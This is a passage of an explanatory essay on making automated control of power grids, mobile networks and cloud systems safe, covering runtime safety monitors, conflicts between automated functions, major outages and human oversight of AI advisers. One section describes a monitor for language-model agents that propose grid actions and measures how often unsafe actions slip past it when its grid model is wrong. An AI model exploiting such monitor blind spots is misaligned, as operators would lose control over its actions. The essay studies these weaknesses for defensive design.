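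Engineers who control equipment many times a second have another reason to prefer Simplex. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note that filters which adjust each action can switch on and off rapidly near a limit and wear out the machinery. Some filters also have to solve a difficult calculation before every action and may not finish in time. The researchers are developing a Simplex design themselves, and its decision module took about 4 milliseconds at worst. These objections matter for voltage control but hardly for restoring a feeder, where a shield is a natural choice because the program makes only a few separate switching decisions and has seconds to check each one.

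### A check is only as good as its model

Suppose a storm cuts the power cable to an island that has 2.0 megawatts of its own generation. A hospital and a waterworks use 1.2 megawatts, and everything else is off. The software proposes to reconnect some homes, and the monitor requires a reserve of 15%:

(1.2 + reconnected load) × 1.15 ≤ available generation.

The monitor allows the software to reconnect 0.5 megawatts because the total load would be 1.7 megawatts, or 1.955 with a 15% margin, which is below the recorded generation of 2.0. It blocks reconnecting 0.6 megawatts because the total with the margin would be 2.07. But the 2.0 figure dates from before the storm, and damage has reduced actual generation to 1.6 megawatts, less than the 1.7 megawatt load the monitor allows.

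| Homes reconnected | Demand plus reserve | Monitor's decision, assuming 2.0 MW | What happens with 1.6 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | 1.495 MW | Allowed | The island has enough power and the full reserve |
| 0.3 MW | 1.725 MW | Allowed | The island has enough power but too little reserve |
| 0.5 MW | 1.955 MW | Allowed | Demand exceeds generation by 0.1 MW |
| 0.6 MW | 2.07 MW | Refused | The homes stay off |

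The monitor's arithmetic is correct in every row. At a demand of 1.7 megawatts, the island can tolerate an error of 0.3 megawatts in the generation figure, but the actual error is 0.4. If the generators' spinning parts store two seconds' worth of full output, the frequency falls by about 0.7 hertz per second and reaches 49 hertz in less than a second and a half. Load-shedding relays then start to disconnect customers. The hospital keeps its power if the relays disconnect the homes first, but if they disconnect the hospital's feeder first, an action the monitor approved has cut off the minimum service.

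The relays can limit the damage because they measure the frequency directly instead of using the outdated figure. Xia (2026) argues in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that a check gives little independent assurance if it relies on the same data as the controller. On the island, a call to the engineer standing beside the generators would give more assurance than a second program reading the same record.

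*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026), a simulation study from August 2026, presents a monitor for language-model agents, which are large language models that can act by calling software tools. The agent has no direct access to the equipment, but it can propose to change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers or do nothing. The monitor first checks that the command is well formed, then calculates its effect on a model of the grid. It refuses any action that would split the grid, overload a line or generator, or disconnect too much load, with a separate cap for critical customers. After a refusal, the grid stays as it is and the case goes to a person or a separately certified controller.

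The test used a random generator rather than a language model to stand in for an agent under attack. In 500 trials on a small test grid, the generator proposed 421 unsafe actions. TwinGridShield blocked all of them, while a check of only the commands' form let them all through. However, the monitor used the same model that determined which actions counted as unsafe. Rafy acknowledges that the result therefore shows only that the program applies its own rules correctly.

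Rafy then made the monitor's model wrong in two ways and measured how many of the unsafe actions it accepted.

| Size of the error | True line ratings lower than in the model | True loads higher or lower than measured |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.2% accepted | 1.9% accepted |
| Up to 10% | 16.9% accepted | 4.0% accepted |
| Up to 20% | 30.1% accepted | 5.6% accepted |

In the ratings column, every line's true capacity is lower than the model's figure by exactly the stated percentage. Load errors vary from place to place and partly cancel, so they do less harm. Disasters can easily produce errors that are all in the same direction. A heatwave, for example, lowers the true capacity of every overhead line in a region because hot air cools the wires less. The exact percentages mean little for a real grid, since Rafy had to invent the line ratings. The model also leaves out voltage, so this monitor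 could not have detected the voltage rise that brought down the Iberian grid, however accurate its data.

### When the limits forbid what the disaster requires

A larger safety margin protects against some of these errors, but it also blocks useful actions. Xia tested monitors that decide whether solar plants may export more power to a simulated local grid. With a margin of 0.5% below the voltage limit, the monitors refused 51% of safe requests, and with a margin of 1% they refused all of them. Every safe request in the test would have brought the voltage within 1% of the limit, so the same margins would block a much smaller share of safe requests in ordinary operation. But a damaged network often has to run close to its limits, so the test may be more realistic for disasters than it first appears.

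On the island, the refused 0.6 megawatts might include a school that shelters people on a freezing night. If the generators really can produce 2.0 megawatts, they can supply the total of 1.8 and still have an 11% reserve. The limit then leaves people in the cold to preserve a margin the island may not need.

One solution is to prepare a wider limit and let a person select it. F-16 fighters have a system that levels the wings and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out and fallen more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, pilots can choose between a normal safety margin and a smaller one for low flying, and can also turn the system off. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. One pilot's comment suggests why. He or she predicted that a single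 needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Operators in a control room may likewise look for a way around a limit that keeps blocking sensible actions.

A utility could prepare an emergency reserve of 10%, which would raise the limit from 1.8 to 1.98, enough to power the school. Engineers can test this setting in calm weather, and managers can decide who may select it and when it expires. The software must not be able to select it. This arrangement is easy to understand, but managers have to guess years ahead which limits people will need to widen and by how much.

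Engineers can sometimes give the advanced controller more room to act without reducing protection. Jäger and colleagues calculate the recoverable set for current conditions instead of the worst case, and let the decision module choose among several fallback controllers. They have tried this only on a small wheeled robot, but the idea also applies to the flood basin, where a second fallback that pumps water out would let the advanced controller fill the basin further. This is the best option where available, but someone has to install the pump beforehand, and it has to work during the flood.

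The most flexible method is to let software rewrite the rules. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, to avoid an explosion. The designers assumed that high water and methane would never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both rules, and in the simulation a learned controller with a fixed shield failed every test. The adaptive shield detects the broken assumption, pauses the controller and changes the rules as little as it can, so that the pump has to run for high water only when there is no methane. The controller then met the revised rules every time.

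The program shows people which rule it has weakened but does not wait for their consent. A rule that software can rewrite is also not a limit in the sense used here. Putting the prevention of an explosion ahead of the prevention of a flood in a mine is uncontroversial, but the same program at a river gate might have to choose whether to protect a town or a farm. People should rank the rules beforehand if they can. A fixed controller that used the repaired rules from the start also passed every mine-pump test, though it pumped less economically, so engineers who foresee the conflict can resolve it themselves.

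Relaxing an assumption is sometimes enough, without changing the rules. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) discusses a device that gives two users access to a shared connection. Its designers assumed that nobody would ever lock the connection. When somebody did, an earlier repair method dropped the rule against granting access while the connection was locked. Assuming instead that every lock eventually ends would have been enough to keep all the original rules. Across five case studies, the researchers found repairs that preserved every rule. Similarly, a utility that assumes a generator is always available could instead assume that it returns within two hours, then check whether its batteries can cover the gap.

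Each of these methods still depends on the model, and a storm that gives people a reason to widen a limit also makes their records less reliable. If the island's true generation is 1.6 megawatts, the emergency reserve doubles the overload from 0.1 to 0.2 megawatts, so operators should measure generation again before they select the wider limit. If the new measurement is 2.0 megawatts, a 10% reserve based on it is safer than a 15% reserve based on a pre-storm record. If it is 1.6, even the emergency setting allows only 0.25 megawatts for homes and the school together, and the managers may have to find another way to heat the school.

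## Preventing automated functions from working against each other

A utility can give every automatic function sound operating limits and still black out a city, because the limits cover what each program does alone. The two local controllers that overload a shared backup line, for example, have each calculated correctly for their own feeder. Functions that work correctly alone can fail together in at least five ways:

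- A program acts on information that was correct when it checked but has since gone out of date.
- Two programs adjust the same quantity towards different targets.
- A program reacts to the effect of its last change by reversing it, then reverses it again.
- After an interruption, so many devices retry at once that the recovering service cannot finish their requests in time.
- The tools for repairing a failure depend on the component that has failed.

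Even a single program can repeatedly reverse its own changes. Suppose software balances two mobile sites by moving 15 percentage points of load from the fuller site to the other whenever they differ by more than 5 points. If the sites start at 60% and 40% full, the first move leaves them at 45% and 55%. They still differ by 10 points, so the software moves the load back and repeats the cycle indefinitely.

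### The Amazon outage of October 2025

All five problems occurred in one outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, on 19 and 20 October 2025 (Pacific Daylight Time). It began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. Before a program can connect to DynamoDB, it must look up the database's numerical address in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory.

Two kinds of software keep DynamoDB's entries in that directory up to date. A planner monitors the machines that receive the database's traffic and periodically writes a new plan for sharing traffic among them. Enactors copy the latest plan into the directory. AWS runs three independent enactors, each in a separate group of data centres, so that a local failure cannot stop them all.

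Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained more in a talk that survives as a machine transcript, Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Only one enactor at a time may update an address, while the others wait and try again. They usually share the waiting evenly, but that night one enactor missed its turn several times in a row and fell far behind. The failure then unfolded as follows:

1. Before starting, the slow enactor had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It did not check again.
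2. While it waited, the planner produced many newer plans, and a second enactor applied one of them to every address.
3. The slow enactor finally got its turn at the database's main regional address and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second enactor started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now the active one.
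5. The deletion removed every numerical address from the record. From 11:48 PM, programs that looked up the database got an empty answer.

The next update should have repaired the record, but each update also saved a pointer to the last active plan so that operators could return to it. That plan no longer existed, and the code could not handle a missing plan, so every enactor's updates failed. The designers had accepted that an old plan might briefly replace a newer one, because the enactors would soon correct it, but they had not anticipated that the plan might be old enough for the clean-up to delete it immediately.

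Engineers identified the source by 12:38 AM. Many of their recovery tools needed a working enactor, so the engineers had to repair some of them first. They restored the records at 2:25 AM, and customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes as stored copies of the empty answer expired.

By then the failure had spread to the software that starts new virtual servers. This software needs a current lease on a physical machine before it can start a server there, and it renews each lease by checking the machine every few minutes. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since midnight. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew all the expired leases, but the requests timed out before it could finish them, and it queued new attempts.

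Suppose such software handles 100 requests a second, each request expires after five minutes, and 90,000 machines need a lease at once. It completes 30,000 in time. The other 60,000 expire, and their replacements join the queue behind them. If the software works through the expired requests first, it takes ten minutes to reach the replacements, and by then they have expired too. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 AM engineers began to limit new work and restart the managing computers, which emptied the queues. All machines had leases by 5:28 AM, after a recovery that took three hours, longer than the original failure.

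New servers then had to wait for their network settings because the software that distributes those settings had its own backlog. Another program put some of these servers into service before the settings arrived. Their health checks alternately failed and passed, so the automation repeatedly removed capacity and put it back. The extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity, some of it healthy. Engineers switched off the failover at 9:36 AM, which restored the healthy capacity and ended the connection errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 PM. AWS says the whole event ended at 2:20 PM, although staff did not finish restoring some customers' data warehouses until 4:05 the next morning.

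AWS disabled the planner and enactors worldwide until it had a fix. According to Howard, engineers finished disabling them at 5:38 AM, had a validated fix on 22 October, installed it in a first region on 24 October and had the automation running everywhere by 28 October. AWS also announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer, which shares traffic among servers, may remove when health checks fail. AWS could tolerate freezing the directory for days because it installs extra capacity weeks ahead. A power network could not freeze its switches for that long during a storm.

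### Load balancing against handover tuning

Mobile networks use several self-organising functions, each with its own goal. Load balancing moves phones out of crowded cells, the areas that single antennas serve. Handover tuning adjusts when phones change cells so that they neither lose their connection nor bounce between two antennas. In simplified form, a phone moves when

neighbour's signal + offset > current signal + margin.

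Load balancing changes the offset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025) reports that handover tuning also changes it, and that operators already use rule-based handover tuning in 4G networks.

Suppose a phone receives its current cell at −90 decibels and a neighbour at −93, where a number closer to zero means a stronger signal. The phone switches only if the neighbour's signal plus an offset exceeds the current cell's signal plus a margin, which here is 2. With no offset the phone stays, because −93 is less than −88. If the current cell is crowded, load balancing may raise the offset to 6. The neighbour's total becomes −87, and the phone moves to the weaker signal. If phones moved this way then lose their connections, handover tuning lowers the offset, the phones return and the first cell fills up again.

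Adamczyk and Kliks (2023) simulated 200 seconds of such a network in *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps*. Load balancing controlled the offset, while handover tuning controlled the margin and how long a phone must wait before switching cells. The researchers compared running the two functions without coordination to giving one priority and rejecting the other's conflicting commands.

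| | No coordination | Load balancing has priority | Handover tuning has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 547 | 508 | 542 |
| Lost radio links | 204 | 217 | 204 |
| Handovers that bounced back | 3,371 | 3,476 | 3,273 |
| Users' satisfaction with their data rate | 63.3% | 63.0% | 65.5% |

Giving load balancing priority prevented 39 blocked calls but caused 13 more lost links. Giving handover tuning priority did better on most measures but, contrary to the paper's summary, left the number of lost links unchanged. About three in five handovers bounced back to the previous cell in every version, so the conflict between the two functions explains little of that problem here. An operator might still prioritize load balancing during a disaster, when many people are trying to place a first call for help.

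A conflict between two automated programs can stay hidden until conditions change. In a test with real radio signals, reported in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) ran two programs that divided one station's capacity between priority and ordinary users every ten seconds. One program took account of the number of priority users, and the other split the capacity equally. With one phone in each group, both programs gave each group 50%. When a second priority phone joined, the first program gave the priority group 58% while the other still gave it 50%, and the allocation kept changing. In one run, a phone's speed swung between about 10 and 24 megabits per second.

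Rejecting the second program's conflicting commands cut the average variation in speed by 78%, but it also stopped the network from splitting capacity equally. Testing the programs with only two phones would have revealed no conflict, and a disaster changes the number and location of users far more than adding one phone does.

### Reviewing protection schemes on the North American grid

Grid operators have faced this problem for longer. A remedial action scheme detects a predetermined condition on the grid, such as the loss of a line, and automatically disconnects generators or customers or reconfigures the network. In *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, Henneberg and Erwin count 552 such schemes in North America, including 282 in the western region, using figures from around 2016.

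On 8 September 2011, two such schemes operated within half a minute during a blackout in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. According to the fact sheet *Sequence of Events* (2012), the first disconnected generators in California's Imperial Valley. This increased the load on a transmission corridor, whose current rose as high as 9,500 amps. A second scheme, set to act at 8,000 amps, then separated the San Diego area from the grid to the north. According to the official investigation, FERC/NERC (2012), the disturbance lasted 11 minutes and left about 2.7 million customers without power.

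The first scheme may not have been decisive, since the corridor had already reached 7,800 amps and another line had just failed. But managing the interaction in advance required knowing about both schemes, and *San Diego Blackout Presentation* (2023) reports that the western grid's reliability organisation and California's grid operator were unaware of the second.

The current rule is PRC-012-2, or NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes*, from the body that writes North America's grid standards. It requires three kinds of review:

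- Before a new or functionally changed scheme enters service, the regional reliability coordinator must approve it. The review includes harmful interactions with other schemes and with protection and control systems.
- At least every five years, a planning coordinator must check each scheme for such interactions again.
- Within 120 days after a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, its owners must examine whether it had unintended effects.

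NERC chose the reliability coordinator because it has the widest view of the grid and is less likely to have a stake in the scheme. The standard took effect on 1 January 2021, and the first five-yearly checks of existing schemes were due by 1 January 2026. In August 2026, *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) still gave the standard's deadlines and listed no replacement among the standards with future effective dates.

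The work of checking schemes for interactions grows faster than the number of schemes. The 282 western schemes form 39,621 possible pairs, and 10% more schemes would mean about 21% more pairs, although most are too far apart to matter. There is pressure to add more. Levitt, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Making Full Use of Transmission Capacity*, recommended the schemes to federal regulators as a quick way to connect power stations and large electricity users, because they let lines run at full capacity without keeping some in reserve. Without that reserve, the lines have less room to absorb an interaction nobody foresaw.

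The rule fits self-adaptive software less well. NERC does not count a change in a scheme's trigger level as a functional change if nothing else changes, so an owner can lower a trigger from 500 to 450 megawatts without a new review. This is sensible when engineers adjust the level occasionally. If software adjusted it every hour, the scheme could begin to interact with a neighbouring scheme years before the next check. The coordinator would therefore need to review the whole range of trigger levels the software may choose.

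### What the countermeasures cost

The simplest remedy is to give each setting a single owner, the only function allowed to change it, but the other functions then meet their goals less well. Ownership also has to cover every setting that affects the same quantity. In Adamczyk and Kliks's simulation, the two functions changed different settings, but all of those settings moved the boundary between cells. The researchers therefore group related settings and check every command against the group, which works only if someone knows which settings belong together. If a disaster cuts off the owner, nobody can change the setting until the ownership expires. The old owner must then stop issuing commands, even if it is never told that another controller has taken over.

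Version numbers prevent an old change from overwriting a newer one if the comparison and the change happen in a single step. For example, if the slow enactor held plan 110 when plan 145 was active, a directory that compared the numbers as it accepted the update would have rejected plan 110. AWS already used a single-step check to confirm which enactor's turn it was, but not to check the plan's age. With version numbers, operators who want to restore an old configuration have to reissue it under a new number. A local controller that has lost contact also cannot get the latest number, so it must either reject all changes or risk accepting an old one.

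A dead band is a range within which software leaves a difference uncorrected. In the example of the two mobile sites, the software stops switching back and forth if the dead band is at least as large as the load it moves:

smallest difference that triggers a move ≥ load moved.

With a dead band of 15 points, the software moves load once and then leaves the remaining difference of 10 points. The drawback is that one site may stay up to 15 points fuller than the other.

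Software needs to wait between moves when its measurements arrive late. If the load figures are a minute old and the software acts every 20 seconds, it makes three moves before the first one's effect appears in the figures, and the sites end up at 15% and 85%. Waiting a minute between moves prevents this but also slows the response to a real failure.

Software can instead delay a command only when the evidence is unclear. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, simulated a coverage function that raises a station's power while an energy-saving function lowers it. If the predicted signal is safely above the minimum, both commands go ahead. If it is clearly too weak, the software reduces or blocks the power cut. If it is too close to the minimum to tell, the software holds back the cut and waits for another measurement, up to a time limit.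 This reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%. However, the method estimates its margin of error from earlier simulations. Its safety guarantee assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, which is doubtful after a storm has destroyed neighbouring masts.

Postponing decisions can also be too cautious. In an earlier simulation with four functions, the method from *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) postponed a decision on two-thirds of conflicts and intervened in a fifth. Its interventions brought, on average, 3.9 times as much net benefit as those made by always intervening. But averaged over all conflicts, its benefit score was only 0.027, compared with 0.034 for always intervening and 0.047 for intervening whenever the expected benefit exceeded the cost.

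Caps on simultaneous changes can stop a chain of removals. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second, and 800 arrive. Health checks can wrongly remove two servers without harm. If they remove a third, the other seven become overloaded, fail their checks and are removed too. A cap of two removals prevents this. But at night, when only 400 requests arrive each second, the same cap can do harm. If five servers really fail, three of them stay in service and receive three of every eight requests, although the five working servers could handle all 400. A cap that varies with the load would avoid this, but it depends on another measurement that may be wrong.

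Staged rollout by region limits the damage from a faulty change but also delays useful ones. AWS took four days to extend its fix from the first region to all of them. A trial also catches only faults that appear quickly. If a timing fault occurs once a year somewhere among 30 regions, a one-week trial in one region has about a 1 in 1,560 chance of revealing it. The enactor fault was already present in every region, and the outage stayed in one mainly because each region had its own automation. AWS is now dividing the database into smaller units with separate address management. Howard acknowledged that such isolation makes a system more complex and can make capacity planning less precise.

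AWS engineers also built a mathematical model to check the possible orders of events. They used it to show that the original design was correct and that the code had gradually diverged from it over the years. Such a model can find timing faults that ordinary tests miss, but engineers have to keep comparing it with the running code.

Recovery tools should work without the automation they are meant to repair. For AWS, that would mean a way to write address records without an enactor. Such a tool costs money to maintain, and it can bypass the checks that normally prevent mistakes. It may also fail when needed, because nobody uses it on ordinary days. In Kazuya's transcript, Howard raises the same objection to a separate fast route for emergency updates. Operators can reduce this risk by using the emergency tool for a few routine changes each month, though this takes some staff time and carries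 a small chance of causing an outage.

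## Giving operators a task they can perform

An operator who never has to act may fail when a disaster comes, just as an emergency tool may fail if nobody uses it on ordinary days. Yet many designs for safe automation rely on a person to notice a problem, understand it and take over in time. Engineers can test whether people can do this, as they test switches and programs.

### The ironies of automation

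The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators must then monitor the automation and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

Skills fade without use, so someone who once ran a plant by hand can become a beginner again after years of only monitoring it. Controlling a process also gives people a sense of its current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get this sense, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without it.

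Monitoring is no easier, because even motivated people cannot watch closely for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the event instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. And if a computer uses more factors to make a decision than a person can consider, the operator cannot check the decision step by step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

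Suppose a control room with 20 operators deals with 1,000 faults a year. Without automation, each operator handles 50 a year. If software takes over 990 of the faults, each operator handles one every two years, and it will be one too unusual for the software. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training. She recommended regular manual control or practice in a simulator, but pointed out that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen.

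Her paper presents an argument rather than an experiment. It applies only to tasks that the system is designed to hand back to a person, so operators do not need to practise what a protective relay does in a tenth of a second.

### Experiments on supervising automation

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with a simulated expert system, which had five levels of automation, from none to full. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide alone. Just after the failure, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the manual group but understood less of what those facts meant. These problems were smaller at intermediate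 levels, which kept people involved in the decisions.

The task was ordinary, and the participants were not professional operators. The experiment shows that people can lose their understanding of a situation within a single session, but it cannot show how much skill a grid operator loses over ten years.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) reviews a second group of experiments, on complacency, which means checking automation less often than its reliability justifies. In one, from 1993, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They detected 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. People monitored much better when they had no other task.

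People also tend to treat silence from an automatic aid as evidence that all is well. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) gave some students a monitoring aid that occasionally failed to report an event. These students responded correctly to 59% of the events it missed, although the gauges showed them plainly. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in novices and in experts, including pilots. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and working in teams did not prevent people from following bad advice. More specific training may help. In an experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some of them to failures of a diagnostic aid during training. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others did.

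Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload, but it worsened people's awareness of the situation and their performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Software that recommends one switching plan is already selecting an action, even if a person carries out the plan. The researchers summarised the results by statistical significance, so their analysis shows the direction of these effects better than their size.

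It is also unclear how well the pattern fits professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning reported that the expected trade-off did not appear among licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test the effect. Professionals have training, procedures and colleagues that students in a laboratory lack, but they also supervise the same equipment for years, which gives complacency longer to develop. A utility therefore has to measure its own staff's failure rate rather than take one from these experiments.

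### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada shows how supervision can fail even when there is plenty of time. According to the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 2:14 PM with no sign that it had failed. The operators expected an alarm to sound if a line went down, and none sounded.

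Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines touched trees and disconnected. Callers reported signs of trouble, but the operators' screens seemed to contradict them. Computer staff had restarted the alarm servers at 3:08 without asking the operators whether alarms were appearing again. The operators did not realise their alarms had failed until about 3:42. At 4:05 another major line failed, and the collapse spread across the region within minutes.

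The operators had an hour between the first and the last of these line failures. The investigators concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 could have prevented the wider blackout. Judged by the time available, this was a decision for people, but they could use that time only if they knew the failures had begun.

A cheap remedy is to send an artificial fault through the alarm system every few minutes and have a separate device check that it reaches the operators' screens. If this test had run every ten minutes, the operators would have known about the failure by 2:24, 41 minutes before the first of the three lines went down. A signal showing only that the alarm computer is on would be weaker protection, because the computer can keep sending it after its alarm program has stalled.

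### Trials of AI advisers in grid control rooms

If automation starts to harm oversight when it selects an action, then how software presents its advice matters. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of ACAT, a tool that uses a neural network to recommend how to keep a grid within its limits if a line or transformer fails. The trial took place in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. It had one participant, who worked through seven scenarios, each with and without the tool, over three sessions.

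The participant solved one of the seven scenarios from memory, so its times could not be usefully compared. In four of the other six he was slower with ACAT, taking 47% longer on average. This was partly because the tool identified places on the grid by number, while operators know them by name. It also did not suggest switching lines or starting idle power stations, which are common remedies, and it recommended load shedding too often, even though the participant solved every scenario without disconnecting any customers.

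In five scenarios he trusted the written procedures more than ACAT on every measure. His trust did not always match the results. In one scenario, he used the tool to find a solution that required less intervention in the grid, but he took almost twice as long and still did not trust it. In another, he tested a solution that removed every violation, then missed a step when he carried it out, and some violations remained.

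The trial had only one participant, so nobody can tell whether his decision to reject the load shedding, which looks like good oversight, came from the tool or his habits. He also said he had not used ACAT long enough to know how reliable it was, and the prototype was at an early stage. The trial gives good evidence of design defects but almost none of how operators in general would respond.

GridOptions, which the Dutch grid operator TenneT has put into a working control room, gives operators a different task, choosing among plans prepared by software. Each evening, it searches for ways to reconnect substations so that no line will be overloaded the next day. According to *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, the software calculates power flows for the possible arrangements of nine substations, then selects about 20 to 30 plans that differ in useful ways. One plan may keep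 the lines cooler, while another needs fewer switching actions. A table shows the highest loading in each hour and how many substations the operator would have to change. The operator may also know something that the forecast left out.

Relatively simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10–20%. But a new set of plans every day would have overwhelmed the operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they use it. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist, which engineers update perhaps once a month after discussing new plans with the operators. The software still recalculates how each plan would perform the next day. The shortlist makes the choice manageable but excludes some better plans, and it may contain nothing suitable after a storm has destroyed several lines.

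Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that comparing the advantages and drawbacks of several plans counters both blind acceptance and blind rejection. This is plausible, but the published results for GridOptions concern line loading, not whether operators notice a bad plan. The framework, whose contributors include grid and rail operators, keeps GridOptions under full human control until it has proved reliable. It also lists the tool's limitations: operators cannot enter their own plan and compare it with the software's, and the tool does not show how uncertain its results are.

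In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) asked operators whether they would use proposed grid arrangements and, if not, why. They turned the answers into rules for the software, so that operators do not have to keep rejecting the same kind of plan. Engineers still have to check the reasons, since an operator may reject an arrangement only because it is unfamiliar.

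Such tools are still far from running a grid in an emergency. According to an analysis by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, existing software for optimising grid connections is confined to test environments or limited control-room support, and its screens for operators are underdeveloped. GridOptions works partly because TenneT moved the decision to the evening before, when an operator can wait an hour for a calculation, but an operator facing a sudden failure cannot study 20 plans.

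### Rescue drones that ask for help

In an emergency, software and people have to divide the work while the situation changes. *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) extends the adaptation loop for this purpose into MAPE-K-HMT, for human-machine teaming. The software also monitors how busy the operators are and how quickly they answer. People contribute observations to the analysis and can change the plan, and both people and software carry out actions. The shared knowledge includes what each is doing and why.

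In one example, a drone in a search-and-rescue group detects fog. It flies lower and more slowly so that its camera can still pick out a person, then sends the operator a message explaining what it detected, what it changed and why. The operator knows that a storm is approaching, which the drone cannot detect, and tells it to return to its original speed but stay low. The drone can adapt without waiting for approval, and the operator has to correct only its speed.

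When a drone may have found a victim, its software scores how likely the object is to be a person and how reliable that result is in the current conditions. If reliability is low, the drone prompts the operator to look at the video. In one version, responsibility returns to the drone if nobody answers in time, and it may start tracking the possible victim. In another, the drone takes no action if a request about a doubtful sighting goes unanswered. The two rules have very different consequences for someone in the water, so the designer has to choose between them explicitly. Tracking is probably the better default when another drone can continue the search.

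The researchers also propose using a workload score to decide when the drones should stop asking the operator. With their example weights, each drone in the air adds 4 points. A serious alert adds 3 points when it appears and 30% less with each time step. Each waiting request adds 1 point per time step. With four drones, a new serious alert and one request that has waited for five steps, the score is 16 + 3 + 5 = 24. Above a threshold such as 60, the drones could make more decisions themselves and merely inform the operator.

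This moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop when the most is happening. That may still be right, because a request doesn't protect anyone if the operator has no time to answer it. But the score does not distinguish an operator who is overwhelmed from one who is slow because the video is hard to judge. The researchers have not validated the score with people or built it into the full system.

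The team also learned from a crash of its own. A pilot was flying a drone by hand when it reported a low battery, so the pilot switched it to hovering mode to land immediately. The autopilot responded to the same warning by climbing for the flight home. The pilot overrode it but now had to land from much higher, and the motors failed on the way down. When an operator takes control, the system has to suspend the automatic functions that would counteract the operator's commands, and the design should specify which ones. The team has also planned, but not finished, a component to detect such conflicts.

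### How many proposals one operator can review

The drone team limits requests about possible sightings to one every ten seconds, to give the operator time to respond. That could still produce 360 requests an hour. A limit on the gap between requests is not enough, because the designer also has to add up the work:

hours of work per hour = proposals per hour × minutes per proposal ÷ 60.

If software sends an operator 30 proposals an hour and each needs three minutes, the operator has 90 minutes of work in every hour. The backlog grows by ten proposals an hour. After four hours, 40 are waiting, and a new one has to wait two hours for review. To keep up, the operator can spend only two minutes on each proposal, with no time for anything else.

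Cutting the load to exactly 60 minutes is not enough either, because proposals do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each takes the same time to review, the average wait before review is

review time × b ÷ (2 × (1 − b)),

where b is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up. With three-minute reviews, the wait is 1.5 minutes if the operator is busy half the time and 13.5 minutes at 90%. Storms make this worse by causing many faults at once. Operators also have other duties. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis based partly on observing TenneT's control room, describes day shifts dominated by planned maintenance, along with telephone calls and information scattered over many systems. Planning for about half an hour of reviews per hour therefore seems prudent, which is room for ten of the 30 proposals.

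For the rest, the designer can group similar proposals for the operator to approve together. The software can also make low-risk changes itself within its operating limits, with the operator checking a sample afterwards.

| Treatment | Proposals per hour | Operator's work |
|---|---|---|
| Individual review | 5 | 5 × 3 = 15 minutes |
| Two groups of six similar plans | 12 | 2 × 4 = 8 minutes |
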